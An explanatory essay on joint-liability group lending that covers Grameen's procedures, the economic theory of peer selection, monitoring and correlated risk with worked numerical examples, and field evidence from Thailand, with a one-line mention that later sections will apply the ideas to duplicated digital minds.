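# Joint-Liability Group Lending and the Evidence on Peer Monitoring

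## What is a joint-liability loan, and what problem was it meant to solve?

In a joint-liability loan, a lender gives money to the members of a small group without requiring them to pledge land or jewellery. If one member does not repay, the others must cover the debt or bear some penalty, usually the loss of further credit. The Grameen Bank in Bangladesh made the arrangement famous in the 1980s, and lenders in many other countries copied it in whole or in part. Economists trying to explain why it might succeed where ordinary banks had failed argued that borrowers who are liable for one another have reasons to pick reliable partners, watch what those partners do with the money and press them to repay. Later experiments supported only parts of this theory. The closing sections cover what the theory and evidence together imply for copies, meaning digital minds duplicated from one original,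 if they vouched for one another.

### Why banks turned poor borrowers away

A bank that lends against a field or a house does not need to know much about the borrower. Collateral deters people who expect to fail, gives borrowers something to lose, and pays the bank if they default. Most poor people have no collateral. In Bangladesh, land and other immovable property made up 74 per cent of the collateral behind formal loans, according to a rural credit survey cited in *Grameen Bank*, a World Bank study by Khandker, Khalily and Khan (1995). Among poor households that had not applied for a bank loan, the most common reason was a lack of land to mortgage (33 per cent), followed by the cost of dealing with a bank (26 per cent). Small loans are also expensive for the bank relative to their size, because they take as much work to assess and collect as large ones.

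A lender without collateral faces four difficulties, which Ghatak and Guinnane (1999), in *The economics of lending with joint liability*, describe in the order they arise over the course of a loan.

Adverse selection arises before a loan is made, when the lender cannot tell safe borrowers from risky ones and charges an interest rate that drives the safe ones away. Suppose one woman wants to husk rice for her neighbours, a steady trade with thin profits, and another wants to carry fruit to a distant market, where it may sell very well or rot. The bank charges both the same rate, high enough to cover the fruit trader's likely failures. The rice husker nearly always repays, so she is paying for the fruit trader's risk, and at some point she stops borrowing. The remaining borrowers are riskier on average, so the bank has to raise the rate again.

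Moral hazard arises after the loan is made. A woman who borrowed to buy a milk cow may put the money into a gamble instead, or neglect the cow, because the bank cannot see what she does and she has pledged no collateral. Charging more interest does not help. Ghatak and Guinnane liken interest to a tax on success, because the borrower pays it only when her project succeeds, so a higher rate weakens her incentive to make it succeed.

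When repayment is due, a borrower may say that her project failed. To check whether this is true, the bank must send someone to look, and the visit can cost more than the loan is worth. Some borrowers have the money but choose not to repay, which is called strategic default. For example, a shopkeeper may keep her cash after a good season, knowing that a court case would cost the bank more than she owes and that she has little for the bank to seize.

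Village moneylenders avoid many of these problems. They live among their customers and know who is reliable, and where they are the only source of credit, borrowers take the threat of being cut off seriously. Khandker and colleagues report that informal sources, mainly moneylenders and relatives, supplied about 72 per cent of rural credit in Bangladesh in the late 1980s, while formal lenders, including Grameen, supplied only about 8 per cent of what the poor borrowed. Professional moneylenders typically charged very high rates. Governments had tried offering cheap credit instead, but much of it went to households that already owned land. Nobody had managed to give an outside bank the moneylender's knowledge and leverage.

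### Where the model came from

Joint liability is older than Grameen. Credit cooperatives first appeared in Germany in the 1850s and numbered about 19,000 by the First World War. The rural ones secured most of their loans with a co-signer, who had to pay if the borrower did not. In April 1908, a rural cooperative in the Prussian Rhineland lent two brothers, both labourers, 100 marks each at 5 per cent, with each brother's signature as the only security for the other's loan.

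Modern joint-liability lending began in Jobra, a village near the University of Chittagong, where the economist Muhammad Yunus taught. Alam and Getubig (2010) tell the founding story in *Guidelines for Establishing and Operating Grameen-style Microcredit Programs*. They wrote it for the Grameen Foundation, a charity that promotes the model, so the account is a favorable one. After the famine of 1974, Yunus met a woman who made bamboo stools and earned about two cents on each. She had to borrow the 20 cents or so that the bamboo cost from a middleman, who then bought the stools at a price he set. Yunus and a student found 42 villagers in a similar position who owed a total of 27 dollars. He lent them the money himself and they repaid it, but local banks still refused to lend to them. In 1976 he launched a research project to lend to them, and in October 1983 a government ordinance turned it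 into an independent bank. By 1994 the bank had over two million members, 94 per cent of them women, and reported that it had consistently recovered more than 90 per cent of its loans.

### How a Grameen-style loan works

Khandker and colleagues describe the procedure as it stood in the early 1990s. Five people of the same sex and village, from different households and none with more than half an acre of land, form a group and elect a chair and a secretary. For two or three weeks they train with a bank employee and save one taka a week. The bank then lends to two of them, usually between 2,000 and 5,000 taka (roughly 50 to 125 dollars at the time). If those two keep up their payments for a month or two, the next two members receive loans, and the chair normally receives one last. Each borrower repays in equal weekly instalments over a year. Because the loans are staggered, the members still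 waiting have an immediate interest in whether the first two repay.

Five to eight groups make up a centre, which meets every week with a bank employee present. Members make all payments openly at these meetings, so everyone knows who has paid.

Programmes differ in how far liability extends beyond the group of five. *Group versus Individual Liability* (Giné and Karlan, 2009) describes two layers at the Green Bank of Caraga, a rural bank in the Philippines that used a Grameen-style programme. If a woman fell behind, the other four in her group had to make up the arrears. If they failed, the duty passed to the whole centre, which began with 15 to 30 members and could grow. Loan officers used their discretion in enforcing these rules. At Grameen itself, a borrower could lose money from a default in another group only through savings funds that the centre held in common. Kenya's Juhudi scheme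 started on Grameen lines, but after every member of some small groups had defaulted, it made everyone in the larger association liable for everyone else. Ghatak and Guinnane think this unwise, because borrowers then guarantee people they had no part in choosing.

Group size involves a similar trade-off. A larger group can absorb more failures, but its members know less about one another and are each tempted to leave the monitoring to others. Grameen settled on groups of five by trial and error.

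These lenders also make borrowers save. Green Bank collected 100 pesos plus 2 per cent of the loan at the start, an extra 10 per cent of each weekly instalment, and 20 pesos at each meeting for the group and centre funds. On a 25-week loan of 5,000 pesos (about 90 dollars), with interest at 2.5 per cent a month on the original sum, the instalment comes to about 230 pesos and the compulsory saving to about 43 more. By the last week the borrower has saved nearly 1,300 pesos, a quarter of what she borrowed. The bank can draw on savings to settle arrears, so they serve as partial collateral for loans usually described as needing none.

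The last component is the dynamic incentive, the promise of further or larger loans to those who repay. First loans at Green Bank ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 pesos, and the size of a borrower's next loan depended on her repayment record, meeting attendance, business growth and savings.

### Group lending is not the same as joint liability

A bank could drop joint liability, so that no borrower is responsible for another's loan, and still keep nearly everything in that description, including the centre, the weekly instalments, the public payment, the savings and the sequence of growing loans. Giné and Karlan, who call joint liability "group liability", distinguish it from group lending, which means only that borrowers meet and repay together. Under individual liability, each borrower is responsible only for her own loan, though she may still repay it at a group meeting.

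Group lending has advantages that don't depend on joint liability. One employee can collect from a whole centre in a single visit. Ghatak and Guinnane mention an early scheme in Malawi in which individual and group loans had about the same repayment rate, but the individual loans took far more effort to collect. Paying in public also puts a borrower's reputation at stake, whatever the terms of her contract. Grameen's high recovery rate is therefore evidence for the whole package but weak evidence for any one part of it, as Ghatak and Guinnane conceded in 1999. Several large lenders have since dropped joint liability while keeping the meetings, and Green Bank removed it from randomly chosen centres to test the effect.

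Sources disagree on whether Grameen practised joint liability at all. Khandker and colleagues report that if any member defaulted, the whole group lost access to new loans. Alam and Getubig reproduce the bank's own position, which is that "There is no form of joint liability" and that nobody has to pay on behalf of a defaulting member. Both accounts can be true, because a rule may create no debt for the partners and still shut them out of next year's loan, and a woman who needs that loan may well pay her neighbour's instalment. The pressure can be severe even without a legal duty. Rahman (1998), in *Micro-credit initiatives for equitable and sustainable development*, found that bank workers and fellow borrowers pressed women hard at the loan centres, and that many kept up their payments only by recycling loans. From 2000 onwards, Grameen softened its system with a flexible loan for members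 in difficulty, partly to relieve the pressure on their partners.

Economists usually represent all these variants with a single liability payment, *c*, which a successful borrower owes when her partner fails. Where the penalty is a loss of credit until the group clears the debt, *c* stands for the burden on the borrower of giving up money today to cover her partner. She bears this burden even if her partner later pays her back, because a borrower who cannot get a loan elsewhere has to do without the money in the meantime.

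### What joint liability is supposed to add

The theories rest on two advantages that villagers have over banks. Neighbours know a good deal about one another, and they can easily punish one another by withholding help or respect, whereas a bank can do little to a person who owns nothing. The researcher Helen Todd, whose fieldwork Ghatak and Guinnane cite, found that many Grameen loan applications misstated what the money was for, sometimes because the bank's own official preferred an uncontroversial answer. The members, however, knew what everybody was doing. Joint liability gives them a reason to act on such knowledge, and economists have proposed that it addresses each of the ways an ordinary loan can fail.

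When a group forms, its members can turn away people they expect to fail (peer selection). During the loans, they can watch how the others use the money and how hard they work (peer monitoring). If a member can repay but doesn't, the others can pressure or punish her (peer enforcement). Each mechanism has its own theory, requires different conditions, and can fail in different ways.

Finally, joint liability can reduce how often a bank must check whether a reported failure is real. Suppose projects fail one time in ten, independently of one another. A bank that lends to individuals faces a claim of failure on one loan in ten, and each claim may need an inspection. If the bank instead lends to pairs, each partner covers the other's loss. When one project fails, the successful partner pays, and she can check the claim herself because she lives nearby. The bank has to consider an inspection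 only when both partners report failure, which should happen to one pair in a hundred. In Ghatak and Guinnane's model, this saving lowers the interest rate and can make lending possible where inspection costs had ruled it out.

The model assumes that partners can see each other's returns without effort or expense, and that a successful borrower earns enough to repay two loans. Two partners might also agree to falsely report failure, so the bank must still inspect some cases where both report failure and seize everything it finds. If a flood ruins both projects, the saving disappears because both partners report failure.

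### A running example

The same example is used for each of the theories that follow. Borrowers have no collateral and are grouped in pairs. A safe project has a 90 per cent chance of returning 200, and a risky one has a 50 per cent chance of returning 260. Both return nothing if they fail, and borrowers' outcomes are independent unless stated otherwise. The lender must recover an average of 115 per loan to stay in business.

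| Project | Chance of success | Return if it succeeds | Average return | Repayment at which the lender recovers 115 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 90% | 200 | 180 | 128 |
| Risky | 50% | 260 | 130 | 230 |

The figures in the last column apply to individual liability when the lender can tell the two kinds apart. Each is 115 divided by the chance of success, because only successful borrowers pay.

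Under joint liability, a woman who owes 125 on her own loan pays only that if both her project and her partner's succeed. If hers succeeds and her partner's fails, she also makes a liability payment of 50, for a total of 175. If her own project fails, she pays nothing. The liability payment covers only part of her partner's debt. Covering all of it would bring her total to 250, more than a safe project ever returns.

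If the lender cannot tell the two kinds of borrower apart, and there are equal numbers of each and no joint liability, it must charge everyone 164, because on average 70 per cent of borrowers succeed. A safe borrower then keeps 32 on average, down from 65 when she was charged 128. A risky borrower keeps 48 on average, up from 15. The single price shifts 33 from each safe borrower to each risky one, although the safe project produces 50 more on average. A safe borrower who could earn 40 in wages would not take the loan, and if all the safe borrowers left, the lender would have to raise the price to 230.

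## Why would borrowers choose safe partners?

The single price of 164 may drive safe borrowers away, even though their neighbours often know how reliable they are. In *Group lending, local information and peer selection*, Ghatak (1999) showed how a lender could benefit from that knowledge without acquiring it. In his model, borrowers know one another's chances of success but the bank does not. The bank announces a repayment *r* and a liability payment *c*, the borrowers pair off as they like, and their projects succeed or fail. To isolate the choice of partner, he assumes that borrowers all work equally hard, everyone who can pay does, projects succeed or fail independently, and everyone cares only about average gains.

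### Why the risky cannot buy a safe partner

Write pᵢ for a borrower's own chance of success and pⱼ for her partner's. She makes the liability payment only when she succeeds and her partner fails, which happens with probability pᵢ(1 − pⱼ). On average, then, her partner costs her

c · pᵢ(1 − pⱼ).

With the liability payment of 50 from the running example, the averages are as follows.

| | With a safe partner | With a risky partner | Saving from having the safe one |
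|---|---|---|---|
| Safe borrower pays | 4.50 | 22.50 | 18 |
| Risky borrower pays | 2.50 | 12.50 | 10 |

Everyone would rather have a safe partner, so a risky borrower might offer a safe neighbour something in return for pairing with her. She has no cash, but she could offer to work in the neighbour's field or promise a share of her takings. The most she would offer is 10, but the neighbour would want at least 18 to give up a safe partner. Safe borrowers therefore pair with each other, and risky borrowers pair among themselves.

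A safe borrower gains more from a safe partner than a risky borrower does, because a partner's reliability matters only to a woman whose own project succeeds. A risky borrower fails half the time, and when she fails she owes nothing, whether or not her partner failed too. In general, having a safe partner instead of a risky one saves a borrower c · pᵢ(pₛ − pᵣ) on average, where c is the liability payment, pᵢ is her own chance of success, and pₛ and pᵣ are the chances that a safe and a risky partner succeed. This saving rises with pᵢ as long as c is above zero, whatever the projects earn.

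Ghatak extends the result to groups of any size and to villages where borrowers of each risk level cannot be divided evenly into groups. A safe borrower who cannot find an equally safe partner outbids others for the next safest one. The displaced partner then does the same among riskier borrowers, and the riskiest woman in the village may end up with no group and no loan. Otherwise, peer selection in this model does not exclude risky borrowers and only determines who is liable for whose loans.

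### One contract, two prices

When borrowers sort into groups by risk, the same contract is cheaper for safe borrowers than for risky ones. A borrower who succeeds expects to pay r + c(1 − pⱼ), where r is the repayment, c is the liability payment and pⱼ is her partner's chance of success. If r is 125 and c is 50, she expects to pay 130 with a safe partner and 150 with a risky one. A bank that knew each borrower's chance of success would also charge risky borrowers more.

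At those terms the lender would lose money if both kinds borrowed, since it would collect an average of 117 from a safe borrower and 75 from a risky one. With equal numbers of each, a repayment of 153 and a liability payment of 45 would bring in the required 115. A safe borrower would then keep 38 on average, up from 32 under the single price of 164, and a risky borrower would keep 42, down from 48. The liability payment cannot go much higher, because a safe borrower whose partner fails already owes 198 out of her 200.

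An extra 6 can decide whether safe borrowers take part at all. Suppose safe women can earn 35 in wages. At a repayment of 164 they stay away, and the risky women who still borrow pay 230 and keep 15 each. Under the joint-liability contract the safe women return and the risky women keep 42, so both kinds gain. Ghatak proves that this can happen but warns that it need not, because risky borrowers also bear larger liability payments. If safe women could earn 40 in wages, the joint-liability contract would not attract them either.

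The bank never finds out which pairs are safe. Ahlin (2020), in *Group lending, matching patterns, and the mystery of microcredit*, argues that this may help explain how microcredit spread so fast. An unsophisticated lender that offers everyone the same group loan could be giving safe borrowers a discount without realising it.

### A menu that makes borrowers reveal themselves

Ghatak (2000), in *Screening by the Company You Keep*, asked whether a bank could offer two contracts such that safe and risky borrowers would choose different ones. Safe borrowers have safe partners, so they seldom make the liability payment and do not much mind a large one. For each 1 cut from the repayment, a safe borrower in the running example would accept 10 more in liability payment, and a risky borrower only 2. The general figure is 1/(1 − p). A loan with a low repayment and a high liability payment therefore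 appeals to safe borrowers.

The projects in the running example earn too little for the bank to sort borrowers this way. A safe borrower can never pay more than 200, so the loan meant for her can't require more than that. A risky borrower who took it would pay only half the time, or at most 100 on average, and the bank needs 115 from her. Suppose both projects returned twice as much on the same loan, 400 for the safe one and 520 for the risky one. The bank could then offer one loan at 230 with no joint liability and another at 100 with a liability payment of 278. The loan at 100 costs a safe borrower 115 on average. A risky borrower with a risky partner would pay 119 on it, against 115 on the loan at 230, so she takes the loan at 230. Each kind of borrower pays what the bank needs from it on average, as it would if the bank knew each borrower's chance of success.

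A single contract can do the same. If c = 115/(pₛpᵣ) = 256 and r = c(pₛ + pᵣ − 1) = 102, both kinds of borrower pay 115 on average.

Ghatak also considers the opposite problem, in which risky projects are not worth funding and get funded only because safe borrowers bear part of their cost. Joint liability then helps by deterring risky borrowers, since each would be liable for a risky partner.

A bank could instead pair neighbouring borrowers, ask each to report on the other, and lend only if the reports are consistent. Ghatak points out that such schemes have several possible outcomes, including one in which everybody tells the same lie.

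### The correction of 2005

*Joint Liability Lending and the Peer Selection Effect* (Gangopadhyay, Ghatak and Lensink, 2005) shows a flaw in this menu. The liability payment is always larger than the borrower's own repayment, so partners can save money by hiding a failure. Suppose two safe women take the loan at 100 and one fails. The successful one owes her own 100 plus 278. If she gives her partner 100 and both declare success, they owe 200 between them and save 178. Ghatak had assumed that the bank learns who failed by inspecting anyone who reports failure, but here neither woman reports it, so the bank has no reason to inspect.

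To rule this out, the liability payment must not exceed the borrower's own repayment (c ≤ r). The best menu under that limit offers risky borrowers the same loan at 230, and safe borrowers a loan at 153 on which each woman is liable for all of her partner's debt. A risky borrower would pay 115 on average with either loan, so she has no reason to prefer the one meant for safe borrowers. The table compares the contracts when both returns are doubled and there are equal numbers of safe and risky borrowers.

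| Contract | Safe borrower pays on average | Risky borrower pays on average |
|---|---|---|
| Lender can tell the two kinds apart | 115 | 115 |
| Individual liability, one price of 164 | 148 | 82 |
| One joint-liability contract at 102, liability payment 256 (fails the 2005 test) | 115 | 115 |
| Corrected menu: 230 without joint liability, or 153 with a liability payment of 153 | 152 | 115 |
| One joint-liability contract at 132, liability payment 132 | 131 | 99 |

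In this village, safe borrowers do worse under the corrected menu than with no joint liability. They do better under it only when more than about 55 per cent of borrowers are risky, because the single price then rises steeply. Gangopadhyay and colleagues find more generally that joint liability can still bring safe borrowers back without hurting risky ones, but in fewer circumstances than Ghatak had claimed, and that safe borrowers no longer do as well as they would if the bank knew who was safe. The lender earns 37 on each safe borrower. A competitor cannot undercut it with a cheaper loan of the same kind, because risky borrowers would switch to that loan too. It could undercut it with a cheaper loan that it refuses to some applicants at random, since the risk of refusal discourages risky borrowers more than safe ones.

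The argument about pairing is unaffected, and so is its simplest application. A single contract at 132, with each partner liable for the other's full debt, passes the 2005 test and cuts the safe borrower's average payment from 148 to 131. Ahlin cites his earlier work showing that, in Ghatak's setting, one well-chosen joint-liability contract is as efficient as any menu of contracts.

Joint liability makes a borrower's repayment less certain, which Ghatak's basic model ignores. A woman who succeeds owes 132 if her partner also succeeds and 264 if her partner fails. When Ghatak allows for borrowers who dislike risk, the best contracts use only as much joint liability as is needed for safe and risky borrowers to choose different contracts.

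### Borrowers who do not know one another

This depends on neighbours knowing who is safe. If they pair at random, safe and risky borrowers can expect equally risky partners on average, and the discount for safe borrowers disappears.

Joint liability might still lower interest rates in another way. In *Peer Group Formation in an Adverse Selection Model*, Armendariz de Aghion and Gollier (2000) studied borrowers who know nothing about their potential partners and a bank that must pay to inspect a project. They found that peer groups could lower interest rates and end the refusal of loans through a "collateral effect", in which borrowers' support for one another's loans serves as collateral. Ahlin's explanation is that risky projects earn more when they succeed, so a bank that inspects them can collect more.

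In the running example, with the original returns, suppose the bank pairs borrowers at random, makes each liable for the whole of her partner's debt, and inspects any pair that does not pay in full. It could then charge 140 instead of 164. A woman who succeeds while her partner fails owes 280, more than either type earns, so the bank takes her whole return, 200 from a safe borrower or 260 from a risky one, and she goes home with nothing. Safe borrowers' average payment falls from 148 to 142, before counting the cost of the inspections, which would be frequent.

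Borrowers may also know each other better in some villages than in others. Ghatak (2002), in *Exploiting Social Networks to Alleviate Credit Market Failures*, imagines one village where everyone knows how risky everyone else is and another where people know only their own risk. A joint-liability loan attracts the safe borrowers from the first village. Safe borrowers in the second would have to take a partner at random, so they stay with the ordinary loan. The ordinary loan's remaining customers are then riskier on average. If half the safe borrowers in the running example left, its price would have to rise from 164 to 182. Some of the remaining safe women might then stop borrowing, and their village as a whole could be worse off.

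### Partners who fail together

So far each woman's success has been independent of her partner's. In farming villages it often isn't, because drought or a fall in the price of rice hits many people at once. Let ρ be the outcome correlation between two borrowers with the same chance of success *p*. The probability that a particular one succeeds while the other fails becomes

p(1 − p)(1 − ρ).

Two risky borrowers who sell in the same market might each have an 80 per cent chance of success in a good season and a 20 per cent chance in a bad one. If good and bad seasons are equally common, each woman succeeds half the time. In either kind of season, the chance that she succeeds and her partner fails is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16 per cent, compared with 25 per cent if their projects were independent. This corresponds to a ρ of 0.36. With a liability payment of 50, she pays an average of 8 for her partner's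 failures instead of 12.50.

Borrowers therefore gain by choosing partners who fail when they do. Ahlin added this to Ghatak's model by supposing that each borrower is exposed to one of two common shocks, or to neither. He proved that in a large population, members of a group end up equally risky and exposed to the same shock. Borrowers compete for safe partners because everyone wants one, but they need not compete over exposure, because two borrowers who both depend on the rain want each other as partners.

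The lender loses what the borrowers save. As ρ, the correlation between partners' returns, rises, the liability payment comes due less often. At ρ = 1 it never comes due, whatever amount the contract sets, because either both partners can repay their own loans or neither can repay anything. The freedom to choose partners therefore gives the bank the benefit of borrowers' local knowledge about risk, but it also lets borrowers undo part of the guarantee.

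The form of the penalty can reverse both kinds of sorting. *Assortative Matching, Adverse Selection, and Group Lending* (2006) shows that the threat of losing future credit can overturn Ghatak's result. Suppose a pair loses access to further loans only if both partners fail, and that access is worth 100 to each of them. A risky borrower now has a strong reason to want a safe partner, because she fails often and a safe partner would usually keep the credit line open when she does. With the liability payment of 50 included, a safe partner is worth 30 to her and only 22 to a safe borrower, so she can outbid the safe borrower and mixed pairs form. She would also want a partner who is unlikely to fail when she does. In this simple version, both reversals occur once the future loan is worth more than the liability payment. Ahlin replies that nobody has shown contracts of this kind to be efficient,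 but lenders may use them anyway, so data are needed to show how real groups form.

### Whom Thai farmers borrow with

Early evidence was indirect. Yunus said of Grameen that "members screen each other out before they arrive at the final five". McKernan's study of 87 Bangladeshi villages, cited by Ghatak, found that people who joined Grameen had unmeasured qualities, such as business ability, that raised their profits. This fits peer selection, but able people may just have been more eager to join.

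Ahlin examined the make-up of groups using a survey from 2000 of borrowers from Thailand's Bank for Agriculture and Agricultural Cooperatives, a government bank that made smaller loans on a group guarantee alone. Groups usually had 5 to 15 members and mostly formed themselves. The interviewers asked up to five members of each group what they would earn in a good year, in a bad year and on average, and Ahlin used the answers to calculate each person's chance of a good year. In the 36 villages with more than one surveyed group, he then compared the actual groups with every other way of dividing the same people. Eight people, for instance, can form two groups of four in 35 ways.

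In the median village, the actual groups were more alike in riskiness than 62 per cent of the alternative groupings. On another measure of risk, based on how widely income varied, the figure was 72 per cent. Random grouping would give 50 per cent. Ahlin could statistically reject random grouping on both measures, but the groups were closer to random than to the near-perfect sorting that the theory predicts.

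The discount for safe borrowers is correspondingly small. With perfect sorting and full liability for partners, a borrower whose chance of success was 25 percentage points higher would pay an effective interest rate 27.5 points lower. Ahlin's rough estimate of the actual discount runs from slightly below zero to 2.5 points. It can be negative because a village is finite and nobody can be her own partner, so a safe borrower's potential partners are slightly riskier than those of a risky borrower. In a village with about 33 borrowers, the safer borrower would pay about 0.8 points more than the riskier one if groups formed at random. Mild sorting may only offset this difference.

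The data also do not show that people picked partners for their safety. Friends and relatives may have grouped together and happened to face similar risks, or members may have become alike after joining. The discount does not depend on how a safe borrower came to have safe partners, but this matters a great deal for the claim that borrowers use what they know to choose well. Field experiments have tried to test that claim directly.

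Results on shared exposure depend on the measure. Members of the same group tended to have had their worst recent year at the same time. In the median village, groups were more alike in this respect than 66 per cent of alternative groupings, though the statistical evidence was weaker than for riskiness. About 85 per cent of the reasons people gave for a bad year were farming troubles such as prices, weather or pests, so they were not simply describing the burden of paying for a partner. However, groups were somewhat more mixed in occupation than chance would produce. Ahlin suggests that the bank encourages variety in traits it can see, such as occupation, while borrowers still match on risks it cannot see. If so, a lender that wants an effective guarantee may need to reward groups for mixing their risks, because a rule about occupations would not be enough.

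## Why would borrowers watch one another's projects?

In peer selection, each woman's project is fixed. Suppose instead that every borrower can run either project from the running example and chooses after she gets the loan. She might tell the bank that she will husk rice, then spend the money on fruit for a distant market. Stiglitz (1990), in *Peer Monitoring and Credit Markets*, argued that joint liability can reduce this moral hazard because it gives her neighbours a reason to care what she does.

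### The price at which a borrower gambles

Under individual liability, a borrower who owes *r* keeps 0.9 × (200 − r) on average from the safe project and 0.5 × (260 − r) from the risky one. The safe project earns 50 more on average before repayment, but she also repays 0.4r more on average, because she repays nine times in ten with the safe project and only half the time with the risky one. She prefers the safe project only when 0.4r is less than 50, so *r* must be below 125.

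The lender must charge 127.8 to recover an average of 115 from safe projects. At that repayment, a borrower keeps 65 on average from the safe project and 66.1 from the risky one, so she chooses the risky one and the lender gets back only about 64 on average. The lender could instead charge 230 and expect everyone to choose the risky project, but then each borrower would keep only 15 on average. A borrower would gladly promise to run the safe project in return for the lower repayment, but the lender cannot enforce that promise.

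Suppose the borrowers are now paired, with the same liability payment of 50 as before. Stiglitz assumes that neighbours see each other's projects at no cost and decide together which to run. Each expects to pay 4.50 for the other's failures if both choose the safe project and 12.50 if both gamble. Gambling together therefore costs each of them an extra 8, so they prefer it only when 0.4r exceeds 58, which raises the limit on *r* from 125 to 145. The lender also collects the 4.50, so it needs a repayment of only 122.8. Since this is below 145, both women run the safe project and keep 65 each, as they would if the bank could see which project they chose.

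The result changes if each woman can switch projects without her partner knowing. When her partner chooses the safe project, a woman expects to pay 4.50 in liability if she also chooses the safe project, but only 2.50 if she gambles. The most a lender can charge before borrowers gamble therefore falls to 120, so borrowers who are charged 122.8 will gamble.

| Arrangement | Repayment the lender needs | Highest repayment at which borrowers stay safe |
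|---|---|---|
| Individual liability | 127.8 | 125 |
| Joint liability, partners choose together | 122.8 | 145 |
| Joint liability, each can switch unseen | 122.8 | 120 |

If borrowers can switch projects unseen, the lender falls short by 2.8, the same as under individual liability. A woman deciding alone cares about the total she expects to owe if she succeeds, which is her own repayment plus what she expects to pay for her partner's failures. That total must stay below 125, but the lender needs it to be 127.8, however the contract divides it between the two payments.

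Ghatak and Guinnane prove the same thing for borrowers who choose how hard to work. Suppose a project costs the lender 100 and returns 500 if it succeeds, and a borrower can choose any chance of success *p* at a cost to herself of 275p². Under individual liability she chooses 61 per cent. Adding a liability payment of 50 leaves that figure unchanged if partners choose separately, but raises it to 72 per cent if they choose together.

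One borrower's risk-taking can also lead her partner to take risks. In the running example, a woman who believes that her partner is gambling will choose the safe project only if the repayment is below 100, because she expects to hand over more of her earnings when her own project succeeds.

### How far Stiglitz's argument reaches

In Stiglitz's model, loan size varies and borrowers dislike risk. The risky project has higher start-up costs, so a larger loan makes it more tempting. The lender therefore lends borrowers less than they want, to keep them choosing the safe project. Joint liability allows the lender to lend more, but it also makes partners carry risks that a bank could bear more easily.

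Stiglitz proves that the gain outweighs this drawback when the liability payment is small. A small liability leaves the borrower almost no worse off, because a lower interest rate compensates her, and it still raises the amount the lender can safely lend. In the running example, where borrowers do not mind risk, a payment of 6 would be enough. His proof does not extend to large payments, and many programmes make members liable for a partner's entire debt.

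In his model, the lender also invites each partner to report the other for gambling, but he expects no reports. A woman whose partner reported her could report her partner in return, so the two would agree to keep quiet. The lender learns nothing, and the whole benefit comes from what the partners decide between themselves.

Stiglitz assumes that partners' projects succeed or fail independently, and he remarks that correlation would only strengthen his case. In the running example, this seems to depend on which projects fail together. Partners who fail together seldom owe each other anything, so correlation between rice huskers makes the safe project more attractive, while correlation between fruit traders makes the risky one more attractive. Once the outcome correlation between risky projects passes about 0.7, with safe projects still independent, the partners do better if both choose the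 risky project, even at 122.8. Monitoring doesn't prevent this, because both partners have agreed to it.

### What watching costs

Stiglitz assumes that borrowers learn about a neighbour's business without effort, just by living nearby. In a second version of their model, Ghatak and Guinnane assume that watching takes effort. Each borrower chooses how closely to watch her partner, and closer watching makes her more likely to notice if the partner breaks their agreement. She can then punish the partner, for instance by refusing to help at harvest.

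At a repayment of 122.8 and a liability payment of 50, a woman who secretly gambles gains only 1.1. If losing her partner's help would cost her 10, a one-in-nine chance of being caught is enough to deter her. Her partner would lose 0.9 × 0.4 × 50 = 18 on average if the gamble went ahead, so the partner has reason to watch as long as watching costs less than that.

If neither borrower watches, each pays 230 and keeps 15 instead of 65, so each gains 50 when both watch, which is more than she gains from her own watching. A larger liability payment would strengthen her incentive to watch, but a safe borrower cannot afford one above about 80, and at that level watching is worth 29 to her. If watching costs between 29 and 50, both women would be better off if they watched, but neither has enough incentive to do so.

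### Peers or a hired monitor

A lender could instead pay someone to visit borrowers. Conning's *Joint-liability Loans Under Moral Hazard* uses game theory to work out where group loans do better than individual loans under outside monitoring, and where they do worse.

A hired monitor may take his pay without visiting the borrower. Suppose that watching a borrower costs anyone 10 and that the lender can see only whether she repays. The lender can offer the monitor a bonus when she does. His visits raise her chance of repaying from 50 to 90 per cent, so he will make them only if the bonus is at least 25. The lender pays it nine times in ten, or 22.50 on average, for work that costs 10. A partner who faces a liability payment of 28 will watch without a bonus, because a default could reduce her own earnings. The borrower ends up with 42.50 under the hired monitor and 55 under the partner. A professional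 could compete only if watching cost him less than about 4.40.

Professional monitors may well be cheaper than peers where there are enough customers. Varian (1989), in *Monitoring Agents with Other Agents*, used Grameen to illustrate the advantages of peer monitoring. In a published comment, Wernerfelt (1990) conjectured that specialists such as credit bureaus work badly on a small scale and would overtake peers in larger markets. He noted that Western banks did not use Grameen's methods. Stiglitz thought these banks might be doing something similar, since a co-signer on an ordinary loan also has a reason to monitor the borrower.

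Varian also showed that a lender gains more from a monitor who lowers the borrower's cost of good conduct by a dollar than from one who raises her cost of bad conduct by a dollar. Both improve her incentives, but lowering the cost of good conduct also makes her more willing to take the loan. By this reasoning, a neighbour who minds her stall for an afternoon is more useful to the bank than one who threatens to report her misconduct.

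### Guarantors who do not borrow

In the German credit cooperatives, the co-signer often had no loan of his own. Ghatak and Guinnane quote minute books that show the cooperatives' committees using local knowledge. In 1909 the cooperative at Leer, in Münsterland, agreed to a loan only if the borrower found a different co-signer. In 1892 it had given another borrower more time because he and his son had been ill and potatoes were expensive. Urban cooperatives, whose members might live across a city and not know one another, lent more like ordinary banks. These cases fit the theory, but they do not show whether co-signers watched borrowers because they were liable or whether villagers already knew one another's affairs.

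A guarantor who does not borrow may also be too cautious, because he pays when the project fails and gains nothing when it does well. He would prefer a project with a 95 per cent chance of returning 150 to the safe project in the running example, even though the safe project earns 37.50 more on average. Laffont and Rey (2003), in *Moral Hazard, Collusion and Group Lending*, list this excess caution among the known drawbacks of group lending and credit the point to work on credit cooperatives by Banerjee, Besley and Guinnane.

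### Why large groups watch less

In groups larger than two, borrowers can leave the watching to someone else. Suppose that in a group of five, the other members share a liability payment of 50 when one member's project fails. If one woman gambles, the other four together lose about 20 on average, or 5 each. If watching costs 10, the four would gain as a group by having one of them watch, but none of them would gain by doing it herself. In a group of 21, each of the others would lose only about 1.

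Stiglitz makes the same argument and adds that the member who watches also bears the ill will from reporting a neighbour. A member's share of the loss shrinks as the group grows only if members split the debt. If a default instead bars every member from another loan, each loses as much in a group of 20 as in a group of five. She still has a reason to watch if nobody else will, though she would rather someone else did.

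Protter and Quintos (2021) tried to calculate the best group size in *Optimal Group Size in Microlending*. They assume that one member's default counts as a default by the whole group, so a larger group has more ways to fail, but also that each member becomes less likely to default as the group grows and its resources increase. With one formula for how fast each member's likelihood of default falls, the best size is close to five, the number Yunus chose. Other formulas they tried give anything from two to more than 500. The preferred formula also implies that a group of five would, at best, get through a loan without default less than half the time, which is hard to reconcile with the recovery rates that Grameen reports. The calculation therefore does little to explain why five is the right number.

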